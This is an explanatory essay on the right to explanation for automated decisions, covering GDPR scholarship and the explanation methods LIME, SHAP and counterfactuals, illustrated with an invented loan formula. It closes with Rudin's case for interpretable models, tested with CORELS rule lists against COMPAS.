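In *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, the legal scholars Selbst and Powles (2017) argued that both papers had neglected the most important words in Articles 13 to 15, which require "meaningful information" about the logic of a decision. They considered this a right to an explanation, whatever it is called. The information has to be meaningful to the person concerned, who is presumably not a technical expert. They proposed a functional test, under which an explanation is good enough if it lets people use their other rights. For instance, a refused applicant should understand the decision well enough to tell whether they have grounds for a discrimination claim.

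They deliberately did not prescribe a method, because requiring every explanation to list the main factors might exclude useful systems that an organisation could explain in another way. The translations gave them some support, since the French and Dutch versions use a word meaning "useful" to describe the information, while the German word is closer to "informative".

Selbst and Powles also rejected the grid. Most trained models are deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same output. Anyone who has the complete rules and their own data can work out their own result. If the lender published its formula and threshold, the applicant could calculate the 83 percent and foresee the refusal before applying. If the lender named the three inputs but withheld the weights, it would describe the system without explaining the decision, but Selbst and Powles doubted that such a list would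 be meaningful. Giving the average importance of each input has a similar weakness, because an unusual applicant may learn nothing from it even if a typical one learns a good deal.

This argument is strongest for small models, since no applicant could use the millions of weights in a large neural network. Selbst and Powles conceded that many machine learning systems were not explainable on either level. They concluded that if the law requires information that a technology cannot supply, organisations cannot lawfully use that technology.

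They found the drafting history less persuasive. Negotiators had made and dropped many proposals, and might have left an explanation out of Article 22 because Articles 13 to 15 already covered it. The directive had guaranteed only "knowledge of the logic involved". The GDPR added the word "meaningful", along with the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. It would be odd if these additions gave people no more than the directive had.

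Draft guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, published while Selbst and Powles's article was in press, contained support for both sides. They required human involvement to be more than token and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, so an employee who signs refusals without reading them would not count. But they also described Article 15 as giving people general oversight rather than an explanation of a particular decision. Selbst and Powles reported this in a footnote and maintained that the two could not be separated so easily.

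Both sides agreed that organisations had to explain how their systems worked in general, so part of the dispute was about whether to call this a "right to an explanation". They disagreed in practice about whether a refused applicant could demand the reasons in their own case, and how far a company could withhold those reasons as trade secrets.

Gianclaudio Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé, in *Why a Right to Legibility of Automated Decision-Making Exists* (2017), proposed "legibility", which combines openness about a system with people's ability to understand it. Margot Kaminski argued in *The Right to Explanation, Explained* (2019) that the GDPR does contain the right, as part of a wider set of duties that make organisations accountable for their algorithms. Wachter and Mittelstadt had meanwhile repeated in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* that no binding right existed.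 Mostowy (2022), in *Explaining Opaque AI Decisions, Legally*, still found scholars divided over whether people could demand an explanation of a single decision.

### The moral case

Someone could accept the sceptics' reading of the GDPR and still believe that people have a moral right to an explanation, and that the law ought to protect it. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends such a right in *The Right to Explanation* (2021). On the theory she uses, rights limit what decision-makers may do, and a proposed right has to meet three conditions. It must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, do so better than the alternatives, and impose only burdens that are tolerable to everyone concerned.

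The interest in this case is what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy, which consists of the abilities to have a say in the rules, to adapt one's behaviour to them, and to hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. Josef K., in Kafka's novel *The Trial*, has none of these abilities. The police arrest him without telling him the charge, he never learns the rules of the court, and a year later he is executed. Vredenburgh gives a milder example from Washington, DC, which in 2009 introduced a complex, proprietary model called IMPACT to identify weak teachers. Teachers who lost their jobs could not find anyone to explain why. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how officials could justify evaluating people by a measure they could not explain.

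People's interest in an explanation is strongest in hierarchical institutions that they cannot realistically avoid. Punishment is legitimate only if people had a chance to follow the rules, and competition for jobs is unfair if only some applicants know what employers are looking for. This reasoning applies equally to opaque bureaucracies and opaque algorithms.

Vredenburgh concludes that decision-makers owe people two kinds of explanation. A normative explanation consists of the relevant rule and the main reasons for it, or for applying it in a given case. People need this to criticise a rule or challenge a mistake. A causal explanation covers what people generally have to do to get a particular result, which helps them plan. The loan applicant would be told what makes borrowers likely to repay, not merely what changes the score. Vredenburgh expects causal explanations of this kind to discourage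 gaming, such as asking for a higher credit limit just to lower the debt ratio.

One objection is that people need only evidence of wrongdoing, not an explanation. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, and his father filed a discrimination complaint based on the test result alone, without any explanation from the employers. Vredenburgh replies that Behm's father was a retired lawyer, whereas most people would not know what such a score was supposed to measure or whether it was a good measure, so they could not tell that they had grounds to complain.

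A harder objection is that no explanation can be both useful and affordable. A simple explanation may leave out the factors that mattered, and only experts can use a detailed one. Tailoring explanations to each person would avoid both problems but cost too much. Vredenburgh answers that people are owed a general description of the rules and free expert help, like that of the caseworkers who could once tell welfare claimants which form they had forgotten to sign.

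Her best example is an Australian welfare system that detected supposed overpayments by spreading a person's yearly income evenly across the year. If someone earned 13,000 dollars in six months and then claimed benefits for six months without work, the system would calculate an income of 500 dollars for every fortnight, including those when the person earned nothing. After campaigners publicised the method, people could correct such mistakes without knowing any more about how the system had handled their own case.

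The reply works well there because the rule was simple and the error affected many people in the same way, but it is less convincing for complex models. Vredenburgh suggests explaining these through a simpler model that imitates their outputs, but accepts that the imitation may be inaccurate and create an illusion of understanding. In that case, she would forbid opaque procedures that leave people unable to learn how to follow the rules when an institution imposes serious harms or distributes things that people are entitled to, but allows that a more abstract explanation may be enough when it distributes benefits.

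In *No right to an explanation*, the philosophers Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that people have no such right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. These kinds include explanations of specific bureaucratic decisions, which supporters of the GDPR right mainly wanted.

### What would count as adequate

Supporters of a right to an explanation set different minimum standards, none of which amounts to publishing the source code. Goodman and Flaxman say an adequate explanation must at least show how the inputs relate to the predictions, so that people can ask which inputs matter most or whether belonging to a minority changes the chance of getting a loan. Selbst and Powles say it must let people exercise their rights, and Vredenburgh says it must give the rules and the reasons for them.

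*Accountability of AI Under the Law* gives the most concrete version, in three questions: which factors weighed most, whether changing one would have changed the outcome, and why similar cases ended differently. For the refused applicant, the debt ratio weighed most, and one fewer late payment would have led to approval. For the third question, suppose a second applicant has the same debt ratio and the same two late payments, but accounts that are six years old on average instead of four. That raises z from 1.6 to 1.8 and the probability from 83 to 86 percent, so the second applicant gets the loan.

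Doshi-Velez and colleagues require an answer to at least one of these questions, so a lender could choose the least embarrassing one to answer. The functional test helps prevent this by making the choice depend on what the applicant needs. Someone who disputes a late payment needs to know whether it changed the outcome, while someone who suspects unequal treatment needs a comparison with similar cases.

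An organisation can often answer questions about a decision without understanding how the model works internally. To learn whether race affected a loan decision, it can change only the recorded race and see whether the output changes. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* uses the same idea to test whether an explanation is faithful to the system. For an applicant's data x, the system gives a prediction ŷ, and the explanation, written as a simple rule, gives a prediction ỹ. The explanation is locally faithful if ỹ equals ŷ for x and for small changes to x. A regulator could measure how often the two agree and require agreement in a certain share of cases, or in certain contexts. The paper argues that this would also protect trade secrets, since the company would not have to reveal the model.

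The method has practical limits. A system can infer race or age from shopping patterns, so an organisation that never recorded those facts cannot check whether they affected a decision. It would have to collect sensitive data to show that it was not misusing them. It also has to decide in advance which facts people may ask about, and keep the data from each decision so it can test the decision later.

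"Accountability of AI Under the Law: The Role of Explanation" also limits when anyone is owed an explanation. The decision must affect someone other than the decision-maker, there must be some value in knowing whether it was wrong, and there must be some reason to suspect an error. The paper treats these conditions as matters of degree. It argues that an AI system should be able to explain its decisions wherever the law would require a human to do so, because decision-makers could otherwise use the software to avoid accountability.

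Requiring a reason for suspicion is a problem when people know little about the decision. The Dutch authorities did not have to tell people that SyRI had produced a risk report about them, so many would have had no reason to suspect an error in it. Article 15 does not require people to give a reason for their request, but they still have to know whom to ask.

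## The view that a black box can be explained from outside

A right to an explanation is of little use if nobody can produce one. In the mid-2010s, computer scientists began to publish methods that explain a particular result without looking inside the model, by altering the inputs and observing how the output changes. An organisation could then use an accurate but complex model, keep its workings secret, and still give people an explanation they could use. The best-known methods are LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations.

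### DARPA's explainable AI programme

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, backed this research early and began planning a programme on explainable AI in 2015. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016) presented the plan to prospective researchers in August 2016. The plan covered explainable models, the interfaces that present explanations to users, and the psychology of explanation. Eleven teams started building systems in May 2017, while a twelfth studied the psychology. The programme ended in 2021.

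Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe two intended users. One is an intelligence analyst who decides which of the software's recommendations to follow up, when many are false alarms. The other is an operator who decides which missions to give an autonomous vehicle. Neither is the person being decided about, so even if DARPA's program had succeeded completely, it would not have shown how to explain a refusal to a loan applicant.

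DARPA assumed that the most accurate methods, such as deep neural networks, were usually harder to explain than less accurate ones, such as decision trees. Gunning and Aha illustrated this with a graph that they called notional and that did not plot measurements. The agency funded three strategies: altering deep networks so that they learned features people understand, developing better interpretable models, and experimenting on a finished model to infer a simpler approximation of it. Only the third, which DARPA called model induction, treats the model as a black box.

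DARPA also decided that only experiments with people could measure whether an explanation worked. Each team was to test its system with full explanations, partial explanations and no explanations, and to compare it with a standard system that could not produce explanations. The teams would measure how satisfied users were, how well they understood the system, how well they performed on a task, and whether they trusted the system when they should.

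*DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021), a retrospective by the programme's managers, reports that the teams ran studies with about 12,700 participants and found no universal solution, because different users need different explanations. The psychologists had hoped to build a computational model of how explanation works but produced only descriptive ones. The assumed trade-off between performance and explainability looked weaker than it had in 2015, since training a system to produce explanations sometimes improved its performance. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021), by one of the teams, reports that many programs trained by trial and error seemed to perform well but were too brittle to explain, and that people formed "fantastically wrong mental models" of AI systems and often held on to them.

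### A loan formula for comparing the methods

An invented lender scores applicants with this formula:

score = −2 + 0.08 × income − 0.9 × missed − 0.6 × (missed and income under 35)

Income is in thousands of euros. "Missed" is 1 if the person has missed a payment and 0 if not, and the last term applies only to people who have missed a payment and earn less than 35,000 euros. The lender grants the loan if the score is 0 or above. An applicant who earns 30,000 euros and has missed a payment scores −2 + 2.4 − 0.9 − 0.6 = −1.1, so the lender refuses.

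Statisticians call the last term an interaction, because the effect of one input depends on another. A missed payment subtracts 1.5 points when income is below 35,000 euros and 0.9 points when it is above. The earlier loan formula had no interactions, whereas a large neural network may have a great many. The formula here is short enough to understand without a special method, so each method's answer can be checked by hand.

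### LIME: a simple model fitted around one case

LIME stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, started from the idea that a model too complex to summarise as a whole may still behave simply in the neighbourhood of one case. The method has five steps:

1. Describe the case in terms that people understand, such as which words a text contains, even if the model itself uses something more abstract.
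2. Generate many variations of the case by randomly removing or changing some of these components.
3. Run the model on every variation and record its output.
4. Give each variation a weight, which is higher the more it resembles the original case.
5. Fit a simple model to the recorded outputs, usually a weighted sum of a few components. Its weights are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

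L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here f is the black box, z is a variation of the original case, and π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) is the variation's weight. D is the distance between z and the original case, and the user chooses σ, the width of the neighbourhood. L therefore measures how badly g imitates f near the original case. Ω(g) penalises complexity, which in practice limits the number of components in the explanation.

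For the refused applicant, the lender would invent people with different incomes, some with a missed payment and some without. If it measures distance by income alone, in thousands of euros, and sets σ to 5, an invented person who earns 32,000 euros gets a weight of 0.85 and one who earns 40,000 gets 0.02. If all the invented people earn less than 35,000 euros, the fit is perfect, and each additional thousand euros adds 0.08 while a missed payment subtracts 1.5.

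Both numbers are correct for this applicant, but they are a poor basis for advice. By the simple model, someone with a missed payment would need to earn 43,750 euros to reach a score of 0. The real threshold is 36,250 euros, because the additional penalty disappears at 35,000. With a wider neighbourhood, the simple model can get the applicant's own score wrong. If the lender uses four equally weighted invented people, one with and one without a missed payment at each of two incomes, 30,000 and 40,000 euros, the best fit is 0.11 per thousand euros and −1.2 for a missed payment. This puts the applicant's score at −0.95 instead of −1.1.

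Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if the black box is very uneven even close to the case, there may be no faithful straight-line model. They suggested measuring how well the simple model fits the variations and showing users the result. In the loan example, the simple model would fit perfectly in the narrow neighbourhood, so this check would not reveal that the figure of 43,750 euros was mistaken. The choice of components can also hide the reason. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no list of image patches will show that it responds to the overall colour.

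LIME did better at finding faults. In one of the paper's examples, a program sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism, and got 94 percent right on posts that were not in its training data. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. This problem could not be seen from the accuracy figure. A developer can check such an explanation against the training data, which a refused applicant does not have.

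### SHAP: dividing the score among the inputs

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that LIME and five other methods produced explanations of the same form, a baseline plus one number for each input. They argued that these numbers should satisfy three conditions:

- Local accuracy: the baseline and the inputs' shares add up to the model's actual output.
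- Missingness: an input that is absent from the case gets a share of zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its share does not fall.

They proved that only one way of dividing the output among the inputs meets all three conditions. It uses the Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. SHAP, short for "Shapley additive explanations", treats the inputs as the players and the model's output as the gain.

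With a single reference customer for comparison, the calculation begins with that customer's inputs and replaces them one at a time with the applicant's. Each replacement changes the score, and the input concerned gets the credit or blame for that change. Because the result can depend on the order, the calculation goes through every possible order and takes the average. The share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

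where M is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs. v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

The loan formula has two inputs, which can be put in two orders. The table compares the applicant with two reference customers, neither of whom has missed a payment.

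| Reference customer | Order of replacement | Effect of income | Effect of missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 40, score 1.2 | Income first | −0.8 | −1.5 |
| | Missed payment first | −1.4 | −0.9 |
| | **Average** | **−1.1** | **−1.2** |
| Income 60, score 2.8 | Income first | −2.4 | −1.5 |
| | Missed payment first | −3.0 | −0.9 |
| | **Average** | **−2.7** | **−1.2** |

The additional penalty of 0.6 applies only when low income and a missed payment occur together, and the averaging assigns half of it to each factor. The formula, the applicant and the refusal are the same in both comparisons, and in both the shares add up to the whole difference between the reference customer's score and the applicant's −1.1. But the top reason changes with the reference customer. Compared with the customer who earns 40,000 euros, the missed payment counts most, while compared with the one who earns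 60,000, income counts more than twice as much as the missed payment.

The uniqueness proof assumes that someone has already chosen what stands in for a missing input, so it does not determine which comparison to use. In practice, SHAP usually compares the applicant with an average over many customers, not with a single one. The choice of customers affects the explanation in the same way, so a bank with wealthy customers will tend to blame income more than a bank with poorer ones, even if both use the same formula.

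Exact calculation also quickly becomes impractical, since 20 inputs already have more than a million combinations. Lundberg and Lee therefore proposed several approximations. One of them, Kernel SHAP, uses LIME's fitting procedure but changes the weights so that the simple model matches the black box exactly for both the applicant and the baseline. In the loan example, this removes the 0.15 error in LIME's wider fit and produces the shares of −1.1 and −1.2. Many of these approximations assume that inputs vary independently. If low earners miss payments more often, the calculation will give weight to combinations that are rare among real customers.

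### Everyday explanations

An applicant who learns that income contributed −1.1 still does not know what income would have been enough. Tim Miller's survey of research in philosophy and psychology, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, helps explain why such an answer can be accurate and still unsatisfying. Miller found that everyday explanations are contrastive, because people ask why one thing happened instead of another. They are also selective, because people rarely expect a complete list of causes and pick out a few, often in a biased way. Statistics do not satisfy people without a causal explanation behind them. Explanations are also social, so what someone includes depends on what they believe the listener knows.

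*Explainable AI* (2017), a short paper that draws on the survey, gives the general form of the question as "Why P rather than Q?", where Q, which researchers call the foil, is what the person expected. A contrastive question is often easier to answer than a request for all the causes, because the answer need only cover the difference between the two cases. The two reference customers in the SHAP table are different foils. If the applicant wants to know why the lender refused instead of approving, a comparison with someone who earns 60,000 euros answers a different question.

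These findings support short explanations, but they describe what people habitually do, not what institutions owe them. A lender may benefit from leaving something out of an explanation, while a friend usually doesn't. The social finding is also a reason not to send everyone the same automatic notice. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* connects that finding with the need for interactive explanations, and credits the contrastive finding with inspiring much of the work on counterfactuals.

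### Counterfactuals: the nearest different outcome

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell doubted that simplified models such as LIME's would help laypeople. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, they argued that such models have to trade off accuracy, ease of understanding and the range of cases they cover, and that nobody had worked out how to convey these limits to a lay audience. They proposed explanations that leave out the model's logic and describe a change that would have led to a different decision. In their example, a person who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 would have received it with £45,000.

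Such statements come from a search. The computer looks for an altered input x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the person's actual data, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered data, and y′ is the desired output. The first part is a penalty for missing the target and the second is a penalty for straying from the person's real situation. The computer raises λ until x′ comes close enough to the target. It repeats the search from different random starting points and keeps the nearest solution, though the others can serve as additional counterfactuals. For a loan, any score at or above the threshold will do.

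The answer depends heavily on the distance d. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell suggested

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is a measure of how much input k typically varies between people. Dividing by it lets the formula combine euros with years. Adding up absolute differences also tends to produce solutions that change only a few inputs, which are easier to communicate.

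The refused applicant has two simple counterfactuals:

- With no missed payment and the same income, the score would have been 0.4.
- With an income of 36,250 euros and the same missed payment, the score would have been exactly 0.

Which change is nearer depends on the other customers. If the median absolute deviation of income is 10,000 euros, the required income rise of 6,250 euros counts as a distance of 0.625. If the deviation is 5,000 euros, the same rise counts as 1.25. When most customers have never missed a payment, the formula gives no distance for the missed payment, because the median deviation is zero and the formula divides by it. The lender then has to invent a scale. If it counts removing a missed payment as 1, the explanation is income when the income deviation is 10,000 euros and the missed payment when it is 5,000 euros.

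Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell showed how much the distance matters with a small neural network of 941 weights that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. With an ordinary squared distance, the search produced fractional and negative values for race. When they restricted race to its two real values, it produced impossible grade averages such as −1.6 and 8.4. With the new distance, the search changed the exam score but not earlier grades. For both Black students among the five examples, it also changed their race to white, which revealed that the predictions depended on race. They warned that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant.

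The paper also noted that researchers already used the same kind of search to fool image-recognition systems, by finding tiny changes to a picture that alter its label. People can barely see these changes, but the altered pictures seem to lie slightly outside the range of real images. A nearby input is therefore useful as an explanation only if it describes a situation that could occur.

The authors thought counterfactuals were easy to compute, and they were for networks like theirs, but finding them is generally intractable. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) divides them into necessary reasons, which are concise but may not exist for a given decision, and sufficient reasons, which always exist but can be very numerous. Both kinds are hard to find except in restricted settings, such as models with only yes-or-no inputs.

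### The case for leaving the box closed

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell left out the model's logic for a practical reason. Some networks had more than ten million parameters, while people can keep about seven items in working memory. A law that required organisations to explain such a network's logic to laypeople might in effect ban many standard methods. A counterfactual has the same form however complex the model is, so a lender would not have to give up accuracy to provide one. It also discloses very little. The statement about 36,250 euros reveals one point on the boundary between approval and refusal, and none of the weights.

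Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell believed that counterfactual explanations could help people understand a decision, contest it, and learn what to change to get a different result in future. They wanted organisations to provide these explanations for both favourable and unfavourable decisions, including those in which a human had taken part. This would have covered many more people than the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who developed LIME, made a related argument for explanation methods that work on any model. They argued that developers can use such methods to compare very different models, and do not need a new method for each new type of model.

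### Who chooses the reasons?

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, accepted that these advantages attract companies but argued that the explanations only look automatic. They examined both counterfactuals and the "principal reasons" that American lenders must give refused applicants. Both kinds of explanation cite a few inputs and withhold the rest, so someone has to choose which inputs count and which changes are realistic.

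Official guidance on the American rules, first published in 1985, lets lenders pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below either people who only just qualified or all applicants, a choice much like the one in the SHAP table. A counterfactual instead compares the applicant with the boundary between approval and refusal. Principal reasons highlight the worst marks against a person, while counterfactuals highlight what would be easiest to change. In the loan example, the missed payment lowers the applicant's score by 1.5 points, more than the whole shortfall of 1.1. A lender that mentioned only the income target would give useful advice but conceal a decisive factor. If that factor were race, the applicant might wrongly believe that the outcome had been within their control.

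A change in the data also may not correspond to anything a person can do. Nobody can undo a missed payment, and a higher income might require a new job, a raise or longer hours. If the model also counts time with the current employer, a new job raises income but resets that time, so an applicant can reach the income target and still be refused. Waiting for a raise improves both inputs, so a smaller raise than the lender suggested may be enough. Statistical distance does not capture these differences, or how the same change can be easy for one person and very hard for another. Someone who needs better health insurance, for example, will probably not stay in a job just to improve a credit score.

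Other assumptions concern the model. If it gives higher scores to people who have been in their job for two to four years than to those who have stayed longer, an applicant can overshoot the target by staying too long. Lenders also retrain their models. If a new version gave income a weight of 0.07 instead of 0.08, the applicant who had raised their income to 36,250 euros would score −0.36. Lenders set interest rates as well as approving or refusing loans, so a lender could tell an applicant how to qualify for an expensive loan without mentioning what a cheaper one would require.

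Barocas and colleagues saw this as a new kind of power. A lender could choose the explanation that helped the applicant most, but nothing would stop it from choosing the one most profitable to itself. To respect applicants' autonomy, it would need to give advice suited to their lives, which would mean invading their privacy to learn about their health, family and plans.

### Replies to the objection

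Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had anticipated part of this. They recommended giving people several different counterfactuals, and they deliberately left out causal links between inputs. They argued that one purpose of a counterfactual is to help people find mistakes in their data, and a mistake in one entry need not affect the others. This is a good answer for someone checking whether a lender wrongly recorded a missed payment, but not for someone deciding whether to change jobs. For models that change over time, they proposed that the law treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that a lender would have to approve anyone who made the changes it described.

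Other researchers proposed letting people explore possible changes themselves. Credit Karma, an American credit-information company, already offered a simulator in which users could try out changes to their credit score. Another proposal was to ask applicants which changes were impossible or unwelcome, or to replace statistical distance with an estimate of how hard each change would actually be to make. These ideas return the choice to the people affected, who know their own circumstances best.

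Barocas and colleagues thought them promising but doubted that companies would adopt them, because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model. In the loan example, if a simulator displayed scores, a person who knew the general form of the formula could work out all four weights from four queries and would then need only to find the 35,000-euro cut-off. Giving applicants more freedom to explore therefore reduces the promised secrecy. A lender that cares mainly about secrecy will prefer to choose one explanation itself, which gives it the most power over the applicant.

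Their own proposals therefore concerned the lender's duties more than the algorithm. At a minimum, organisations should disclose how they generate their explanations. Lawmakers might also impose a fiduciary duty, like a lawyer's duty to a client, to choose explanations in the applicant's best interests. Researchers should study what people do after they receive an explanation.

### Explanation cards

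In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) respond to the demand for disclosure. They propose that the organisation supplying an explanation attach a card stating which conclusions people can and cannot draw from it. Recipients currently have to guess this. To provide the card, the organisation would first have to run additional tests on the model.

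The paper illustrates the guessing with a 32-year-old who earns 50,000 dollars and has 4,000 dollars in her account. The bank refuses her a loan and suggests that she increase her balance to 14,000 dollars. She plans to earn a little more and save for two years, assuming that a balance above the target would also be enough and that the advice will still apply when she is 34 and has a higher income. She may also assume that similar applicants would get similar advice. With a complex model, all of these assumptions can be false even though the counterfactual is correct.

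The paper calls a counterfactual stable if the favourable outcome also holds throughout some range of values around it. It proves that people can learn nothing reliable from a counterfactual about how the model behaves elsewhere if it has no such range and the same advice would not work for similar applicants either. The target of 36,250 euros in the loan example has this weakness. An applicant who reached 36,200 euros would still be refused, and someone who now earns 29,000 would fall short after the same raise. Any search for the smallest change risks this problem, because it tends to stop right at the boundary. A card for this applicant could instead suggest 37,000 euros and state that any higher income would also be enough while the formula stays the same. It could add that if the missed payment was an error, the lender would have approved the loan at any income of 25,000 euros or more.

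In the paper's own example, which uses German credit data, the card's advice to the applicant is to open a savings account and put in at least 100 marks. This works only if the applicant does not open a checking account, a condition few applicants would have guessed. The card also shows that housing makes no difference and that a new job or more dependants could change the result.

A card for SHAP is harder to write. In the paper's medical example, a doctor sees that SHAP values for age rise from younger to older patients and may conclude that the predicted risk of heart disease rises with age. But for one patient, the predicted risk fell when the researchers increased only the age. This can happen because a change in age also alters the shares of other inputs. In the loan formula, income similarly affects the share of a missed payment. Compared with a customer who earns 40,000 euros, that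 share is −1.2 for someone who earns 30,000 but only −0.9 for someone who earns 36,000. The proposed card plots the SHAP values of the 50 most similar patients, together with the largest and smallest changes in prediction when age varies. If those two changes are far apart, the doctor should not use the plot to judge the effect of age.

Cards would meet Barocas and colleagues' minimum demand for openness about the method, and could go further by revealing when advice is fragile. But the organisation would write the card itself, so it would keep the power to choose the reference customer or the counterfactual. Günther and colleagues argue that cards could help companies meet transparency duties under the AI Act, but they left user testing to future work. They calculated the ranges for their loan card directly from the branches of a decision tree. Such ranges are harder to find in more complex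 models. For one patient and a model that combined 100 large decision trees, the SHAP card showed only that the plot could not be related to the prediction. A hospital in this position would need a different explanation or a simpler model.

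## The view that high-stakes decisions need models people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that when a decision can seriously harm someone, organisations should use interpretable models instead of trying to explain black boxes afterwards. By this argument, a hospital making such decisions should start with a simpler model.

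### Why an explanation "must be wrong"

If a second model always gave the same result as the black box it explains, the organisation could use the second model and discard the black box. If the organisation still needs the black box, the two models must give different results in some cases, and the explanation is wrong in those cases. An explanation that agrees with the black box in 90 percent of cases is wrong in the other 10 percent, and a refused applicant cannot tell whether theirs is one of them.

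The lender can tell whether the two models agree, because it can run both on the applicant's data. But two models can agree on the result for different reasons. Rudin imagines a black box that predicts rearrest from age and criminal record. Both are correlated with race in the data she has worked with, so a second model could match most of the predictions by using race, although the black box never used it. For this reason, she thinks the news organisation ProPublica was wrong to conclude that COMPAS depended on race after fitting a simple formula that included race to COMPAS scores. She would call such formulas "summaries of predictions" or "trends", not explanations.

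This argument works best against methods like LIME, which imitate the model. It is weaker against counterfactuals, which can be exactly true without imitating the model, as with the statement that the applicant in the previous section needed an income of 36,250 euros. Rudin objects to counterfactuals because, as Barocas and colleagues also argued, the lender rarely knows which change would be easiest for the applicant.

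Black boxes also make it hard to take account of facts outside the data. According to Rudin, COMPAS scores do not depend on how serious the current crime is, so judges have to factor in its seriousness themselves, and many may not know that the score leaves it out. They would see the omission immediately in a published formula.

### The proposed duty

Rudin suggests that for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid deploying a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, which would force them to try some. She considers a right to an explanation too easy to satisfy, because it is unclear whether the explanation has to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model.

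She accepts that the stricter duty could discourage companies from useful work if lawmakers applied it too broadly. The duty's effect would depend on how often an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

### Rule lists against COMPAS

A rule list is a series of if-then statements. The reader starts at the top and stops at the first one that applies. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, a paper that Rudin co-wrote, present CORELS, a program that finds such lists. One of its lists predicts whether a defendant in Florida will face a new charge within two years:

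1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

CORELS looks for the list that minimises

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ at 0.005, the value in the main experiment, an extra rule must correct at least 0.5 percent of the cases to be worth including. Checking every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS builds lists one rule at a time and calculates the lowest total that each unfinished list could still reach. If a complete list already has a lower total, the program drops the unfinished list and all its extensions. It finally proves that no other list made from the same conditions has a lower total than the one it found. A regulator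 enforcing Rudin's duty could use such a proof to learn how well short lists can fit the training data.

Angelino and colleagues compared the lists with COMPAS on the records of 6,907 people from Broward County, Florida. They repeatedly trained CORELS on nine tenths of the records and tested it on the rest. On average, the lists were right 66.5 percent of the time and COMPAS 66.0 percent, a difference much smaller than the variation between test groups. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, and other more complex methods did not do significantly better.

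Both COMPAS and the lists wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. The lists do not use race, but Black people in these records were younger on average and had more past crimes, an average of 4.4 against 2.6. Being readable did not make the lists fair, but it made the likely source of the disparity easy to find. Anyone reading the list above can also see that it flags a 19-year-old man with no record but not a 19-year-old woman with no record, a difference that a defence lawyer could challenge.

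Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, needed only two inputs, age and the number of previous convictions. Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018) gives the accuracy of their model as 67 percent. COMPAS reached 65.4 percent, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*

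The company that sells COMPAS, formerly Northpointe and now equivant, disputed the study. Its *Official Response to Science Advances* states that the risk score has six inputs, not the 137 that Dressel and Farid reported, and that most of the others are used to assess people's needs. The company also suspects that the two researchers tested their model on the data they had used to build it, which would exaggerate its accuracy. The CORELS comparison is not open to this objection. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, who have no ties to the company, agree in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* that relatively few of the changeable factors COMPAS records, such as employment or drug use, affect its overall risk score.

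The correction weakens one of Rudin's arguments. She had calculated that if people mistype 1 percent of answers, over half of all COMPAS questionnaires will contain an error, because each has more than 130 questions. With six answers, the figure is about 6 percent. But the correction supports her larger point, because a score with six inputs is probably simple enough to read. Rudin had already inferred from COMPAS's documentation that it would be interpretable if it were public. The comparison shows that secrecy did not make COMPAS more accurate in Broward County. It is weaker evidence about complex models, since COMPAS does not seem to be one.

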